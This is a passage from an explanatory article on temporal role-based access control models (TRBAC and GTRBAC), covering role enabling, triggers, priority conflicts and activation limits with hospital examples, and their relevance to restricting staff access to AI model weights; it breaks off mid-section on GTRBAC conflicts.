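# Temporal and context-constrained role activation, and what it adds to time-bound access to model weights

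## What does it mean for a role to be available only at certain times?

Temporal role-based access control is a way to control who may use a computer system's resources and when. It builds on role-based access control (RBAC), in which an administrator gives permissions to roles, such as "nurse" or "release engineer", and the people or programs that hold a role get its permissions. The temporal version also limits when each role is available. A role may be available only on weekday mornings, for example, or only for two hours after another role becomes available. Computer scientists in Italy and the United States developed the two main formal models, Temporal RBAC (TRBAC) in 2001 and Generalized Temporal RBAC (GTRBAC) in 2005, using examples from hospitals and offices. Companies that train large AI models now face a similar problem, because their staff sometimes need to handle the files that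 hold the trained model but should not always be able to.

### The parts of RBAC

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) builds the basic model from four sets. Users (U) are whoever acts on the system. Permissions (P) are approvals to do a particular thing to a particular object, such as reading a file or crediting an account. Roles (R) are job functions. A session (S) is a period of use in which a user has switched on one or more of their roles.

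Two relations tie the sets together. Role assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, records which users may hold which roles. Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions go with which roles. A user can hold many roles and a role can have many users, and the same goes for permissions. Each session *s* belongs to one user for as long as it lasts, and its set of active roles must satisfy

roles(*s*) ⊆ { *r* : (user(*s*), *r*) ∈ UA }.

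The permissions available in the session are the union, over every *r* in roles(*s*), of { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA }. A user can switch on only the roles an administrator has assigned them, and gets the permissions of the roles switched on, which may be far fewer than the permissions of all the user's assigned roles.

The main benefit of roles is that they make permissions easier to maintain. When an employee moves to another job, the administrator changes a role assignment. Without roles, someone has to revoke the old permissions one by one and grant the new ones, as Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) note in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*. A role also stays in place when the people in it change. Sandhu and colleagues mention duties that rotate through several people, such as duty physician or shift manager, and the engineer on call is another example. The US National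 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sponsored much of the early work, dates the formal model to 1992 and the American national standard to 2004 on its project page, *Role Based Access Control RBAC*. According to an analysis cited there, most users in enterprises of 500 or more people had RBAC by 2010.

*TRBAC* (Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, 2001) and *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2005), which introduced the two temporal models, both define a user as a human being or an autonomous agent. Ferraiolo and colleagues acknowledge this wider meaning but limit users to people for simplicity. The wider meaning is the useful one for an AI developer, because programs do much of the reading and writing of model files, and a training job can hold a role just as an engineer can.

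### Assignment, enabling and activation

Basic RBAC does not limit when a role can be used. The base model of Sandhu and colleagues lets users decide when to activate a role, so an engineer who receives one on Monday can activate it at three o'clock on Sunday morning, and on every Sunday after that, until an administrator removes the assignment. Ferraiolo and colleagues wanted permissions to lapse once the duty was over, which they call "timely revocation of trust". To achieve this, they used a rule against activating certain roles together, which forces a user to drop one before taking up the other, regardless of the time of day.

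The temporal models put a second gate between the assignment and the session. Whether somebody can use a permission at a given moment then depends on the answers to three separate questions:

- Who may hold the role? Role assignment is the record that a user may hold it.
- When is the role available? Role enabling makes it available, so that users assigned to it may activate it.
- Who is using it now? Role activation is a user's act of taking up an enabled role in a session, and only this act confers the permissions.

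Both papers use the example of part-time staff, whom a company authorizes to work only between 09:00 and 13:00 on working days. Joshi and colleagues add that the company may also limit the role to two hours of active time per session. The examples below cover a few moments in the week of a part-time clerk who holds this role permanently.

| Moment | Assigned? | Enabled? | Active for her? | Result |
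|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 08:30, she tries to start early | Yes | No | No | The system refuses the activation |
| Tuesday 09:15, she has logged in but not taken up the role | Yes | Yes | No | She may activate it, but has none of its permissions yet |
| Tuesday 09:30, she activates the role | Yes | Yes | Yes | She can work |
| Tuesday 11:30, two active hours later | Yes | Yes | No | The limit ends her activation, though the role stays open to others |
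| Wednesday 13:00, one hour after she activated it | Yes | No | No | The role closes, and her remaining hour goes with it |
| Saturday 10:00 | Yes | No | No | The system refuses the activation |

Her assignment never changes, so an auditor who looked only at the list of role holders would not learn when she could get in.

TRBAC can express everything in the table except the two-hour limit. Its formal state lists which roles are enabled at each instant, with exceptions for named users, but doesn't record who has activated them, so it cannot time or count activations. In GTRBAC, a role is disabled, enabled, or active, meaning that at least one user has activated it. Joshi and colleagues fault TRBAC for not distinguishing enabling from activation. This criticism is fair of the formal model but less so of the paper's text, where Bertino and colleagues already allow an activation only if the role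 is enabled and the user is entitled to it at the time of the request.

GTRBAC can limit when a user is assigned to a role, as well as when the role is enabled. TRBAC limits only when the role is enabled. When both limits apply, a user can activate the role only while it is enabled and she is assigned to it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a role enabled from time 3 to time 6 and again from 8 to 11. A user assigned to it from 1 to 5 can activate it only between 3 and 5. Another user, assigned from 4 to 10, can activate it from 4 to 6 and from 8 to 10. Between 6 and 8 she is still assigned to the role but can't activate it.

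### Model weights and the people who need them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large model has billions of them, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as representing what the model knows. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the state of the training process, which allows an interrupted run to restart from that point. A long run produces a series of checkpoints, and a late one may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

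Whoever copies the weights can run the model. While the weights stay on the developer's machines, outsiders reach the model through an online service, where the developer can refuse requests and close accounts. The developer can do neither with a copy on someone else's hardware. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance on models with published weights, warn that organizations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity, told CBS News that the usual safeguards become "effectively meaningless" once the weights are open. Both warnings concern weights released on purpose, but a stolen copy would behave the same way.

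In its 2024 report on weight security, the research institute RAND calls model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organization. Its advice included keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and authorizing fewer people to access them. When announcing the report, RAND (2024) said that AI developers had not widely adopted any of its priority measures, though all were feasible within a year. A follow-up, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), lists 262 controls meant to protect weights against organized cybercrime and insiders.

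The timing of access matters as well as the perimeter because of insiders. In January 2026 American prosecutors won the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took confidential documents on AI chips and supercomputing systems to build a company in China. McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, stresses that such conduct relies on routine credentials and approved tools. The case shows that permission to read files is often all a thief needs. However, Ding did not steal weights, and limiting access to certain times would not by itself have stopped him, since he could copy files during his working day.

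Yet a developer cannot cut the number of authorized people to zero. A large training run goes on for weeks or months across thousands of processors, and some of them fail. Usually a program reloads the last checkpoint and carries on without an engineer touching the file. Sometimes that does not work because the checkpoint is corrupt, or because the model has begun to get worse and someone must compare two saved copies to find out when the decline started. An engineer can also be needed after training, when a system that serves the model to customers breaks down at night. These failures are handled by whichever engineer has the on-call window, the shift during which a named engineer must deal with them. The developer knows weeks ahead who will be on call, but not which night something will fail in a way that needs an engineer.

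### Standing, time-bound and just-in-time access

The simplest way to meet the need is standing access, which a person keeps even when not using it. It causes no delay in an emergency, but an attacker who steals any holder's account can use that access at any time. Former employees have described something similar at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone who could open the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. The complaint concerned code and documents, not weights, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders and foreign states.

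A time-bound grant is a single permission or role assignment issued with an expiry time. Just-in-time access is given only when a need arises and withdrawn soon after. The two are different, though they often go together. A contractor whose permission lapses at the end of the year has a time-bound grant, even though he may not need it on most days. An engineer who receives a permission when an alarm sounds and loses it when she has repaired the fault has just-in-time access. An expiry time on her permission is a backstop in case nobody remembers to withdraw it.

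In 1996, Sandhu and colleagues observed that the holder of a powerful role can normally keep it switched off and activate it when needed, which is close to the just-in-time idea. This protects against the holder's own mistakes, but it gives little protection against someone who has taken over the account and can activate the role just as easily. A role that its holder can activate at will therefore still counts as standing access.

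The part-time clerk doesn't exactly fit any of these descriptions. Her assignment is permanent, but she can use the role for only four hours on a working day. A schedule enables and disables the role, so nobody issues her anything on Tuesday morning.

### From periodic permissions to temporal roles

The work behind the two models began with permissions for individual users. Bertino, Bettini and colleagues (1998), in *An Access Control Model Supporting Periodicity Constraints and Temporal Reasoning*, attached a recurring period to each authorization, which the system granted when the period began and revoked when it ended. The paper already uses the example of the part-time employee with the short working day. Older software could do part of this. The Ingres database could restrict a permission to certain hours and weekdays but could not give it an expiry date. Kerberos, an authentication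 system, issued tickets that typically expired after 8 to 24 hours, but its tickets only proved who the client was. TRBAC moved the timetable from the single permission to the role and added triggers, which can open or close one role when another opens. Bertino and colleagues believed it was the first role-based model with either feature. Its first version appeared at a workshop in Berlin in July 2000, on the same programme as the first proposal for a NIST standard, as dblp's *RBAC 2000* records, and the journal article followed in August 2001. GTRBAC added timetables for assignments and limits on activation. It started as a Purdue University technical report, Joshi, Bertino and colleagues' *Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control Model (GTRBAC) Part I*, and was published in a journal in January 2005. Elisa Bertino was an author of all three models.

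This history makes scheduled roles harder to compare with expiring grants than it first appears. Recurring access does not require roles, since the 1998 model provided it for individual permissions. Joshi and colleagues also point out that some organizations need a role that is always open while the users assigned to it come and go, which nearly describes time-bound role assignments. The practical difference may seem small too. An engineer who is on call one week in four needs either thirteen grants a year or one assignment and a timetable, and a short script could issue the thirteen grants. To be worth using at an AI developer, the formal models have to do more than replace that script.

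## How does TRBAC switch roles on and off by the calendar?

A short script could open one role at nine and close it at one. TRBAC is more elaborate because an organization may have many such rules for many roles, and these rules can trigger or contradict one another. The model has a notation for recurring times, several kinds of rule that use it, and a procedure for working out which roles are open at any given time.

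### Writing down recurring times

TRBAC takes its notation from the 1998 model for individual permissions. In that model, Bertino and colleagues define a calendar as an endless series of consecutive intervals, numbered by integers. Hours, Days, Weeks, Months and Years are all calendars. Hours is the finest, and they build the others by grouping the intervals of a finer calendar. Days groups hours into sets of 24, Weeks groups days into sets of 7, and Years groups days in a repeating pattern of 365, 365, 366 and 365. They note in a footnote that the last pattern is imprecise, since the full leap-year cycle takes 400 years.

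A calendar C₁ is a subcalendar of C₂, written C₁ ⊑ C₂, if a whole number of C₁'s intervals exactly fills each interval of C₂. Days is a subcalendar of both Weeks and Months, but Weeks is not a subcalendar of Months because most months begin or end in the middle of a week.

A periodic expression starts from a coarse calendar and picks out intervals in finer and finer ones. Its general form is

P = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ Oᵢ·Cᵢ ▷ r·C_d

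The part before the triangle sets where each interval starts, and the part after it sets how long the interval lasts. C₁ to Cₙ are calendars, each a subcalendar of the one before. Each Oᵢ is either a set of positions, such as {3, 7}, or the word "all", and O₁ is always "all". The length is r units of the calendar C_d, which must be a subcalendar of Cₙ. Every calendar is a subcalendar of itself, so C_d can be Cₙ. The Σ only joins the steps and involves no arithmetic.

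Bertino and colleagues illustrate the formula in the TRBAC paper with

all·Years + {3, 7}·Months ▷ 2·Months

To read it, take every year, find the third and seventh months, and start a two-month interval at the beginning of each. The result is March to April and July to August, every year without end. The part-time clerk's hours need one more step:

all·Weeks + {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}·Days + 10·Hours ▷ 4·Hours

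Weeks begin on Sunday in this scheme, so the second to sixth days are Monday to Friday. The tenth hour of the day begins at 09:00, and four hours later is 13:00. A public holiday that falls on a Tuesday is still the third day of its week, so the expression includes it, and the administrator needs another rule to keep the role disabled that day.

Administrators can also define their own calendars. For an engineer who is on call one week in four, a calendar called FourWeeks could group the weeks in fours. The expression all·FourWeeks + 1·Weeks ▷ 1·Weeks then denotes the first week of each group.

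Since a periodic expression P has no first or last interval, TRBAC pairs it with two outer bounds, [begin, end]. Both are dates, precise to the hour, and the end may be infinity. A moment *t* belongs to the pair, written *t* ∈ Sol([begin, end], P), if it falls within one of P's intervals and between the bounds. With the bounds [1/1/2000, 12/31/2000], the two-month example covers four months of 2000 and nothing later. An organization can use the bounds to stop a recurring schedule when a project ends.

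Administrators write these expressions, but the software numbers the hours from a fixed starting point and works with remainders. If hour 1 begins at midnight, a night from 21:00 to 09:00 consists of the hours whose numbers leave a remainder of 22, 23 or 0 to 9 when divided by 24. The software can therefore test any moment, however distant, with one division.

### The rules in the role enabling base

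The standing rules of a TRBAC policy make up its role enabling base, which contains periodic events and role triggers.

A periodic event has the form (I, P, p:E). I is the outer bounds and P is the periodic expression. E is the action, either "enable R" or "disable R" for some role R, and p is its priority. Priorities are ranked from ⊥ (lowest) to ⊤ (highest), with as many levels between them as the organization wants.

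A role trigger makes the opening or closing of one role depend on what happens to others:

E₁, …, Eₙ, C₁, …, C_k → p:E after Δt

The Eᵢ on the left are events, such as "enable R", and the Cᵢ are status conditions, such as "enabled R" or "¬enabled R". The event "enable R" occurs at the moment the role is opened, while the condition "enabled R" holds for as long as the role is open. A trigger fires when all its events occur and all its status conditions hold at the same moment. The action on the right follows after the delay Δt, or immediately if the rule gives no delay. TRBAC doesn't test the left-hand side again when a delayed action falls due.

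The administrator, whom the paper calls the security officer, issues run-time requests, which are not part of the base. They have the form p:E after Δt, so they too can take effect at once or later. If no priority is stated, a standing rule gets the lowest, ⊥, and a run-time request gets the highest, ⊤. No standing rule may have priority ⊤, so an administrator can always overrule the schedule.

Bertino and colleagues give two example requests, one that closes a role for trainee nurses and one that opens a role called emergency-doctor. The emergency role shows how TRBAC can approximate just-in-time access. If no standing rule opens the role, it stays closed until someone asks for it. The administrator can then send two requests together, one to open the role now and one to close it after four hours. Unlike a personal grant, this opens the role for everyone assigned to it.

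### Shutting out one user

An administrator can bar one person from a role while leaving it open to everyone else. In the paper's example, Mary, a nurse in training, has done something potentially dangerous. The request "disable nurse-on-training for Mary" bars only her from the role. A later request, "re-enable nurse-on-training for Mary after 1", lets her use the role again one hour after the administrator issues it.

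TRBAC records an exception as a (role, user) pair next to the list of open roles. A user assigned to a role can activate it if the role is on the list and no exception pairs her with it. The exception stays until an event removes it, so Mary is still barred from the trainee role after it closes in the evening and reopens the next day.

In the TRBAC paper, exceptions that bar a particular user can appear wherever ordinary events can, including in periodic events and triggers, so an administrator could bar Mary from a role every Friday by timetable. Exceptions can only take access away, so Mary can never activate a role that is closed to everybody else. Joshi and colleagues understate the model when they object, in their technical report on GTRBAC, that TRBAC can bar a user only through a run-time request.

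### When two rules disagree

Two rules conflict when one would enable a role and the other would disable it at the same moment. The rule with the higher priority takes precedence. If the priorities are equal, disabling takes precedence, just as a denial commonly overrides a permission in access control. Bertino and colleagues adopt this principle as the most conservative choice for security.

An event p:enable R is blocked if q:disable R occurs at the same moment and p ⪯ q. An event p:disable R is blocked only if q:enable R occurs at the same moment and p ≺ q. If the two events have equal priority, the disable event therefore blocks the enable event.

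The paper's Example 3.3 has four events at one moment, with priorities High (H) and Very High (VH):

- H: enable R0
- H: disable R0
- VH: enable R1
- H: disable R1

For R0 the priorities are equal, so the disabling stands. For R1 the enabling has the higher priority, so it stands. The set of unblocked events, Nonblocked(S), is therefore {H: disable R0, VH: enable R1}. The disabling-first rule only breaks ties, so an administrator who gives an enabling rule a high priority can override every lower-priority rule that disables the same role.

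### From one hour to the next

TRBAC describes the system's history with two sequences. EV(*t*) is the set of events at time *t*, and ST(*t*) is the set of roles enabled at time *t*. Let On(*t*) be the set of roles that an unblocked event in EV(*t*) enables, and Off(*t*) the set of roles that an unblocked event disables. The next status is then

ST(*t* + 1) = (ST(*t*) ∪ On(*t*)) \ Off(*t*)

The new set of open roles is the current set plus the roles in On(*t*), minus those in Off(*t*). If there are individual exceptions, ST also contains the (role, user) pairs, and the same procedure adds and removes them.

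In TRBAC, a role stays enabled or disabled until an event changes its status. Every role normally starts disabled, so a role is never available unless a rule or request enables it. A periodic event that enables a role "at night" does not end at dawn by disabling it, so the administrator has to write a second periodic event to disable it. If she forgets, the role stays enabled day and night from then on.

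Under the formula, an event in one hour changes a role's status in the next, so every change comes an hour late when Hours is the basic calendar. A finer basic calendar would shorten this lag. The paper's description of the hospital schedule leaves the lag out, as does the one below.

### A day at the hospital

The paper's main example is a hospital with five roles, for day doctors, night doctors, day nurses, night nurses and nurses in training. Four periodic events open the night doctor role at night and close it by day, and do the reverse for the day doctor role. The nurse roles have no schedule of their own, so triggers open and close each one along with the doctor role for the same shift. Two more triggers open the trainee role two hours after the day nurse role opens and keep it from outlasting the day nurse role. Bertino and colleagues include the delay because they assume that nurses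 have urgent work in the first two hours and can't supervise trainees.

For simplicity, the paper counts the first twelve hours of each day as night. The trace below instead uses the hours from Joshi and colleagues' own hospital example, where day runs from 09:00 to 21:00.

| Time | What happens | Roles open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | The night timetable continues | Night doctor, night nurse |
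| 09:00 | The timetable switches the doctors' roles, and triggers switch the nurses' roles | Day doctor, day nurse |
| 11:00 | The delayed trigger opens the trainee role | Day doctor, day nurse, trainee |
| 21:00 | The timetable switches the doctors' roles back, and triggers switch the nurses' roles and close the trainee role | Night doctor, night nurse |

The trainees get ten hours. If the hospital moves the start of the day to 08:00, the administrator changes only the doctors' timetable, and triggers move the nurses' and trainees' hours with it. This is the main thing triggers add to a plain timetable, where someone would have to change the hours of all five roles and keep them consistent.

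In TRBAC, a periodic event occurs in every hour that its expression covers, not just the first. From 09:00 to 20:00, the timetable enables the day doctor role every hour, and each time the trigger enables the day nurse role. This in turn schedules the trainee role to be enabled two hours later. The last two of these actions are due at 21:00 and 22:00, when the day nurse role is disabled. The trigger that disables the trainee role also fires at both hours. If the two triggers have equal priority, disabling takes precedence and the trainee role stays disabled. If the enabling trigger had higher priority, the trainee role would remain enabled until 23:00 with no day nurse available to supervise.

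The hourly repetition also limits how long an emergency order lasts. If an administrator closes the night doctor role at 23:00 with a run-time request, the request overrides the timetable for that hour, but it occurs only once, so the timetable opens the role again at midnight. To keep the role closed, the administrator has to repeat the request every hour or remove the periodic event. Barring the individual users also works, because those exceptions persist.

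A better remedy is to write the timetable with one event that opens the role in the hour beginning at 21:00 and another that closes it in the hour beginning at 09:00. The role keeps its status between these events, so an emergency closure lasts until the next evening.

That version has its own weakness when a trigger has a delay. Suppose the day nurse role opens once, at 09:00, so the trainee role is due to open at 11:00, and the administrator closes the day nurse role at 10:00. The closing trigger fires, but the trainee role is already closed, so nothing changes. At 11:00 the delayed opening takes effect because nothing blocks it, and the trainees can get in without a day nurse. The administrator can prevent this with a second request at 10:00, to disable the trainee role after one hour, but only if she remembers that the opening is pending.

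### A trigger that does not fire

Triggers can set off other triggers at the same moment, and the paper's Example 3.4 shows what happens when one trigger in such a chain fails. The base has four triggers with no delay, and no role is open at the start. At time 0 the administrator asks for R0 to open one hour later. The request and all four triggers have the lowest priority.

| Trigger | Does it fire at time 1? | Result |
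|---|---|---|
| enable R0 → enable R1 | Yes, because the request enables R0 | R1 opens |
| enable R0 → disable R2 | Yes, for the same reason | R2 is to close |
| enable R1 → enable R2 | Yes, because R1 opens | R2 is to open, but the disabling wins the tie |
| enable R2 → enable R3 | No, because the enabling of R2 is blocked | R3 stays closed |

From time 2 onwards, only R0 and R1 are enabled. The third trigger fires, and "enable R2" is among the events of time 1, but that event is blocked, and a blocked event can't set off another trigger. TRBAC admits an event only if it is caused by a periodic event, a run-time request or a trigger set off by unblocked events. Enabling R3 would have no such cause.

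A simple script might run the first, third and fourth triggers before the second. It would then open R3 because R2 had opened, before determining that R2 should be closed. TRBAC avoids this mistake by considering all the events of a moment together. Under this approach, some sets of triggers have no consistent outcome, or have several, so the model needs an advance check, called safeness, to reject them.

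Some later versions of TRBAC leave out triggers. *Mining Hierarchical Temporal Roles with Multiple Metrics* (2016) replaces the role enabling base with a role-time assignment, which covers only conditions of time. *Security Constraints in Temporal Role-Based Access-Controlled Workflows (Extended Version)* (2015) keeps only periodic events that never conflict, and omits triggers because of the problems they may cause. Both versions give up much of what separates TRBAC from a timetable that an ordinary scheduling script could run.

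### What TRBAC cannot express

TRBAC keeps no record of activations, so an administrator can't restrict a night doctor to three hours of active use or allow only five night doctors at a time. Bertino and colleagues suggest that future triggers might take into account the number of users activating a role.

The missing record also matters when a role is disabled. TRBAC checks that a role is enabled when a user asks to activate it, but its formal rules have no step that ends existing activations when the role is later disabled. Whoever builds the system has to add that step. Otherwise, if a role is disabled at 13:00, a user who activated it at 12:55 could keep using it.

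TRBAC does not put time limits on role assignments. This is awkward for an on-call rota, where the role is always needed but the person holding it changes. If four engineers take weekly turns, TRBAC cannot directly assign each of them the same role for one week in four. The administrator could create four roles with identical permissions, one for each week of the cycle, or keep one role and write periodic exceptions that bar each engineer from it for three weeks out of four.

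Exceptions can also imitate an expiry date. A periodic event that bars a contractor from 1 January onwards has nearly the same effect as an assignment that ends on 31 December, but it is less safe when somebody makes a mistake. If the administrator forgets the exception, the contractor keeps his access. Similarly, a fifth engineer who joins the rota without any exceptions can use the role every week. With assignments that run only for stated periods, a forgotten entry would leave the person without access, and he would probably report the problem.

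TRBAC does not schedule the permissions attached to a role either. Joshi and colleagues describe an online course in which students gain access to one more lecture each week. In TRBAC, the professor would need to create a separate role for each lecture and assign every student to all of them.

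## How does GTRBAC limit the use of a role once it is available?

GTRBAC keeps TRBAC's timetables and triggers and adds a record of activations, which TRBAC lacks. The system can therefore track how long and how often an available role is used, and can end someone's use while the role stays available. GTRBAC also extends timetables to user assignments and to the permissions attached to a role.

### Three states and the moves between them

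Joshi and colleagues allow the following moves between GTRBAC's three role states, disabled, enabled (open, but not in use) and active (in use by at least one user):

| Event | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| The system enables the role | Disabled | Enabled |
| A first user activates it | Enabled | Active |
| Someone activates it again | Active | Active |
| A user deactivates it, and other sessions still use it | Active | Active |
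| The last session deactivates it | Active | Enabled |
| The system disables the role | Enabled or active | Disabled |

A role can't go straight from disabled to active. In the text of the earlier technical report by Joshi and colleagues, a role returned to disabled when its last user left. Under that rule, if the only nurse using a role finished early, her colleagues could no longer have activated it. In the 2005 article, the role returns to enabled instead.

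Disabling a role also deactivates it in every session where it is active, a step missing from TRBAC's formal rules. In the technical report's procedure, a disabling event that takes effect produces a deactivation event for each of those sessions. Removing a user's assignment to the role deactivates it only in that user's sessions. A session with other active roles continues with those roles.

The article leaves the system's builders to decide what happens when a role closes while a user is halfway through a transaction. Stopping the transaction could leave a file half written, while letting it finish means the user is still using permissions after the role has closed.

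### Timetables for users and permissions

GTRBAC uses the same form as TRBAC for periodic events, (I, P, p:E), but E can now also assign a user to a role, assign a permission to a role, or reverse either assignment. Each role, user and permission can therefore have its own hours. If E(r) is the set of moments when role r is enabled, A(u, r) the set when user u is assigned to it, and B(p, r) the set when permission p belongs to it, then u can obtain p through r only during

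E(r) ∩ A(u, r) ∩ B(p, r)

and only by activating r at some point in that time.

The earlier example of a role open from time 3 to 6 and from 8 to 11 illustrates the first two sets. The technical report's version adds a user who is assigned to the role from 2 to 12 but can use it only while it is open.

Some roles can stay enabled all the time, with time limits on each user's assignment instead. The technical report describes a hospital where patients use roles to open doors and call lifts. These roles are always enabled because patients may arrive at any time, and each patient is assigned to one for the expected length of their stay. Mary, for example, is assigned to the delivery patient role from 1 to 20 December. Similarly, four engineers on an on-call rota can share one permanently enabled role, each with an assignment that recurs every fourth week, so the administrator no longer needs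 four copies of the role.

GTRBAC can schedule the permissions within a role, so the online course needs only one role for all students, whereas TRBAC would need a separate role for each lecture. The professor sets the schedule. Each lecture is available from the start of its week until the course ends. The homework appears three days after the lecture, and the solution replaces it a week after the lecture's week ends. For the first lecture, students can therefore access the homework from day 3 to day 14 and the solution from day 14 onwards.

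### Openings and assignments with a fixed length

In TRBAC, an administrator who enables a role must also arrange for it to be disabled. GTRBAC's duration constraints can do this automatically. They limit how long a role stays enabled, or how long a user or permission stays assigned to it.

Joshi and colleagues write the general form as ([(I, P) | D], Dₓ, p:E), where Dₓ is how long the event E stays in force. The optional part in square brackets sets when the constraint itself applies, either during recurring intervals (I, P) or for a single stretch of length D after something switches the constraint on. Without it, the constraint applies at all times.

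In the technical report's example, Mary, a part-time nurse, may hold the day-duty role for three hours each workday after another nurse, Cathy, has activated it. Nobody needs to know in advance when Cathy will start. Mary's assignment is a time-bound grant, and it is close to just-in-time access because a trigger issues it. GTRBAC can therefore express expiring grants as well as scheduled roles.

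### Why activation has no timetable

GTRBAC doesn't set periodic times for activating a role, because users decide when to activate one. The model treats each activation as a run-time request from the user, to take effect immediately or after a stated delay. A trigger can't activate a role for a user, but it can deactivate one, and an activation can set off a trigger.

This restriction improves security. If a timetable activated an engineer's role every evening, her session would have the role's permissions even on nights when she did not need them.

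### Four limits on use

The system can limit how long activations last and how many there are, although it can't schedule them. GTRBAC has four kinds of activation constraint, each of which can apply to the whole role or to one user.

| Limit | For the whole role | For one user |
|---|---|---|
| Total active time | The time that all users together may spend in the role | The time that this user may spend in it |
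| Longest single activation | The length of any one activation, whoever makes it | The length of any one activation by this user |
| Total number of activations | The number of times that all users together may activate the role | The number of times that this user may activate it |
| Number at once | The number of activations that may run at the same time | The number that this user may have running at the same time |

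The technical report illustrates the time limits with a video library. The role of film viewer has 600 hours of active time a week, and each subscriber may use six of them, except Mary, who has arranged for ten. A single activation can last up to two hours, or three for John, who has asked for longer. Mary must activate the role at least five times to use her ten hours, and John at least twice to use his six. The library can also limit the number of simultaneous viewers to what its servers can handle, and the number of sessions per subscriber so that one person can't take all the places.

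When the 600 hours run out, the role remains enabled, but nobody can activate it for the rest of the week, and the system ends any activations still running. The hours count per session, so 200 people watching at once use up the week's allowance in three hours. When the allowance is nearly used up, the technical report's procedure may end only some of the activations. If three sessions are running and two hours remain, it stops one session and lets the other two continue for an hour. The administrator has to choose the criterion for which sessions to stop, such as priority or time already spent.

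A limit on how long each activation can last is weaker, because a user who wants more time can activate the role again. Joshi and colleagues compare it to a parking limit, and a driver can often come back and park again. The limit is useful when someone forgets to log out, but only a limit on total time or on the number of activations prevents users from reactivating the role to get more time.

Administrators also need to set individual allowances. If they set a role-wide total without a per-user default, each user's allowance defaults to the whole total, and the first subscriber to arrive could use all 600 hours.

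The printed algorithm does not fully enforce these totals. The pseudo-code in *A Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control Model for Developing Secure Systems* (Joshi, 2003) resets a user's remaining time to the full allowance whenever she activates the role. Taken literally, it would let a subscriber with six hours a week start again with six hours after every film. If a time limit remains in force while the role is closed, the pseudo-code also deducts the hours of closure from the role's total, though nobody can be using the role. The definitions in the text are clearer, and a programmer would do better to implement those.

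### Limits that apply only at certain times

Like a duration constraint, an activation constraint can apply during recurring intervals, for a single stretch of time, or every time the role opens. For example, a role that is open from 09:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 17:00 could have a limit of three activations in total.

| Form | When the limit applies in this example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (C) | Every time the role opens | Three activations in the morning and three in the afternoon |
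| (I, P, C) | Every day from 10:00 to 12:00 | Three activations in those two hours, and no limit outside them |
| (D, C) | For five hours after an administrator switches it on at 11:00 | Three activations between 11:00 and 16:00, with one count for both openings |

With the form (C), every opening of the role renews the allowance, even an unscheduled one. If an administrator reopens the role at 20:00 for an emergency, users get three more activations. Closing and reopening the role by mistake would also renew the allowance. The video library needs the form (I, P, C), with one interval per week, because its 600 hours must last the whole week however often the role closes.

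The event "enable c" switches a constraint c on, and "disable c" switches it off. Either event can come from an administrator's request or from a trigger, so a hospital could use a trigger to tighten the limits on one role whenever another becomes available. An administrator can't use these events on a constraint of the form (I, P, C), which switches on and off according to the calendar.

### A trainee and her supervisor

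The article combines most of these features in a policy for a hospital.

| Part of the policy | Content |
|---|---|
| Opening hours | The day doctor role is open from 09:00 to 21:00, and the night doctor role from 21:00 to 09:00 |
| Scheduled assignments | Adams is a day doctor on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, Bill on the other four days, and Carol every day from 10:00 to 15:00 |
| Permanent assignments | Elizabeth is a day nurse, and Ami is a nurse in training |
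| Duration constraint c₁ | For six hours after c₁ comes on, any opening of the trainee role lasts two hours |
| Triggers for the day | When the day nurse role opens, c₁ comes on; ten minutes after Elizabeth activates that role, the trainee role opens |
| Triggers for the night | The night nurse role opens and closes ten minutes after the night doctor role does |
| Activation limits | Ten day doctors at once, five night doctors at once, and two hours of total active time in the trainee role |

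The policy has no rule that opens the day nurse role, so this example assumes that it opens at 09:00, along with the day doctor role. If Elizabeth activates the nurse role at 09:30, Ami's morning goes as follows.

| Time | What happens | State of the trainee role |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The day nurse role opens and c₁ comes on until 15:00 | Disabled |
| 09:30 | Elizabeth activates the day nurse role | Disabled |
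| 09:40 | The delayed trigger opens the trainee role | Enabled |
| 09:45 | Ami activates the trainee role | Active |
| 11:40 | The two hours end, the role closes and Ami's activation ends with it | Disabled |

In TRBAC's hospital example, the trainee role opens two hours after the day nurse role, even if no nurse has arrived. In GTRBAC's version, it opens only once a particular nurse, Elizabeth, starts work. If she is ill, the trainee role stays closed without anyone having to change the timetable.

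The limit on total active time matters once there is a second trainee. If both trainees activate the role at 09:45, together they use up the two hours by 10:45. The system then ends both activations, although the role stays available until 11:40. If Elizabeth activates her role again later in the six hours, the trainee role becomes available again with another two hours of active time.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that a trainee can have access only if Elizabeth is present, but their rules do not guarantee this. They check that she has started work, and none of them disables the trainee role if she leaves. If she logs out at 10:00, Ami can carry on until 11:40. The hospital could add a trigger that disables the trainee role when Elizabeth deactivates hers. But if she logged out at 09:35, the delayed enabling of the trainee role due at 09:40 would still go ahead, as it can in TRBAC.

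The article treats the six-hour period as the time in which the trainee role can open, but c₁ only limits how long an opening lasts. If Elizabeth activates her role at 15:30, after c₁ has lapsed, the trainee role opens at 15:40 and no rule in the policy closes it. The activation limit would still restrict the trainees to a combined two hours of active time.

The notation can also cause errors. In the thesis, Joshi describes a limit of ten day doctors at once, but the formula in his policy table caps the total number of activations of the day nurse role at ten. A hospital that entered the formula would turn away the eleventh nurse to log in, even if the first ten had already gone home. The notation distinguishes the two kinds of limit by short labels, which an administrator could easily confuse.

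### When events and limits conflict

More kinds of rule produce more kinds of conflict. GTRBAC deals with conflicts between events in a fixed order:

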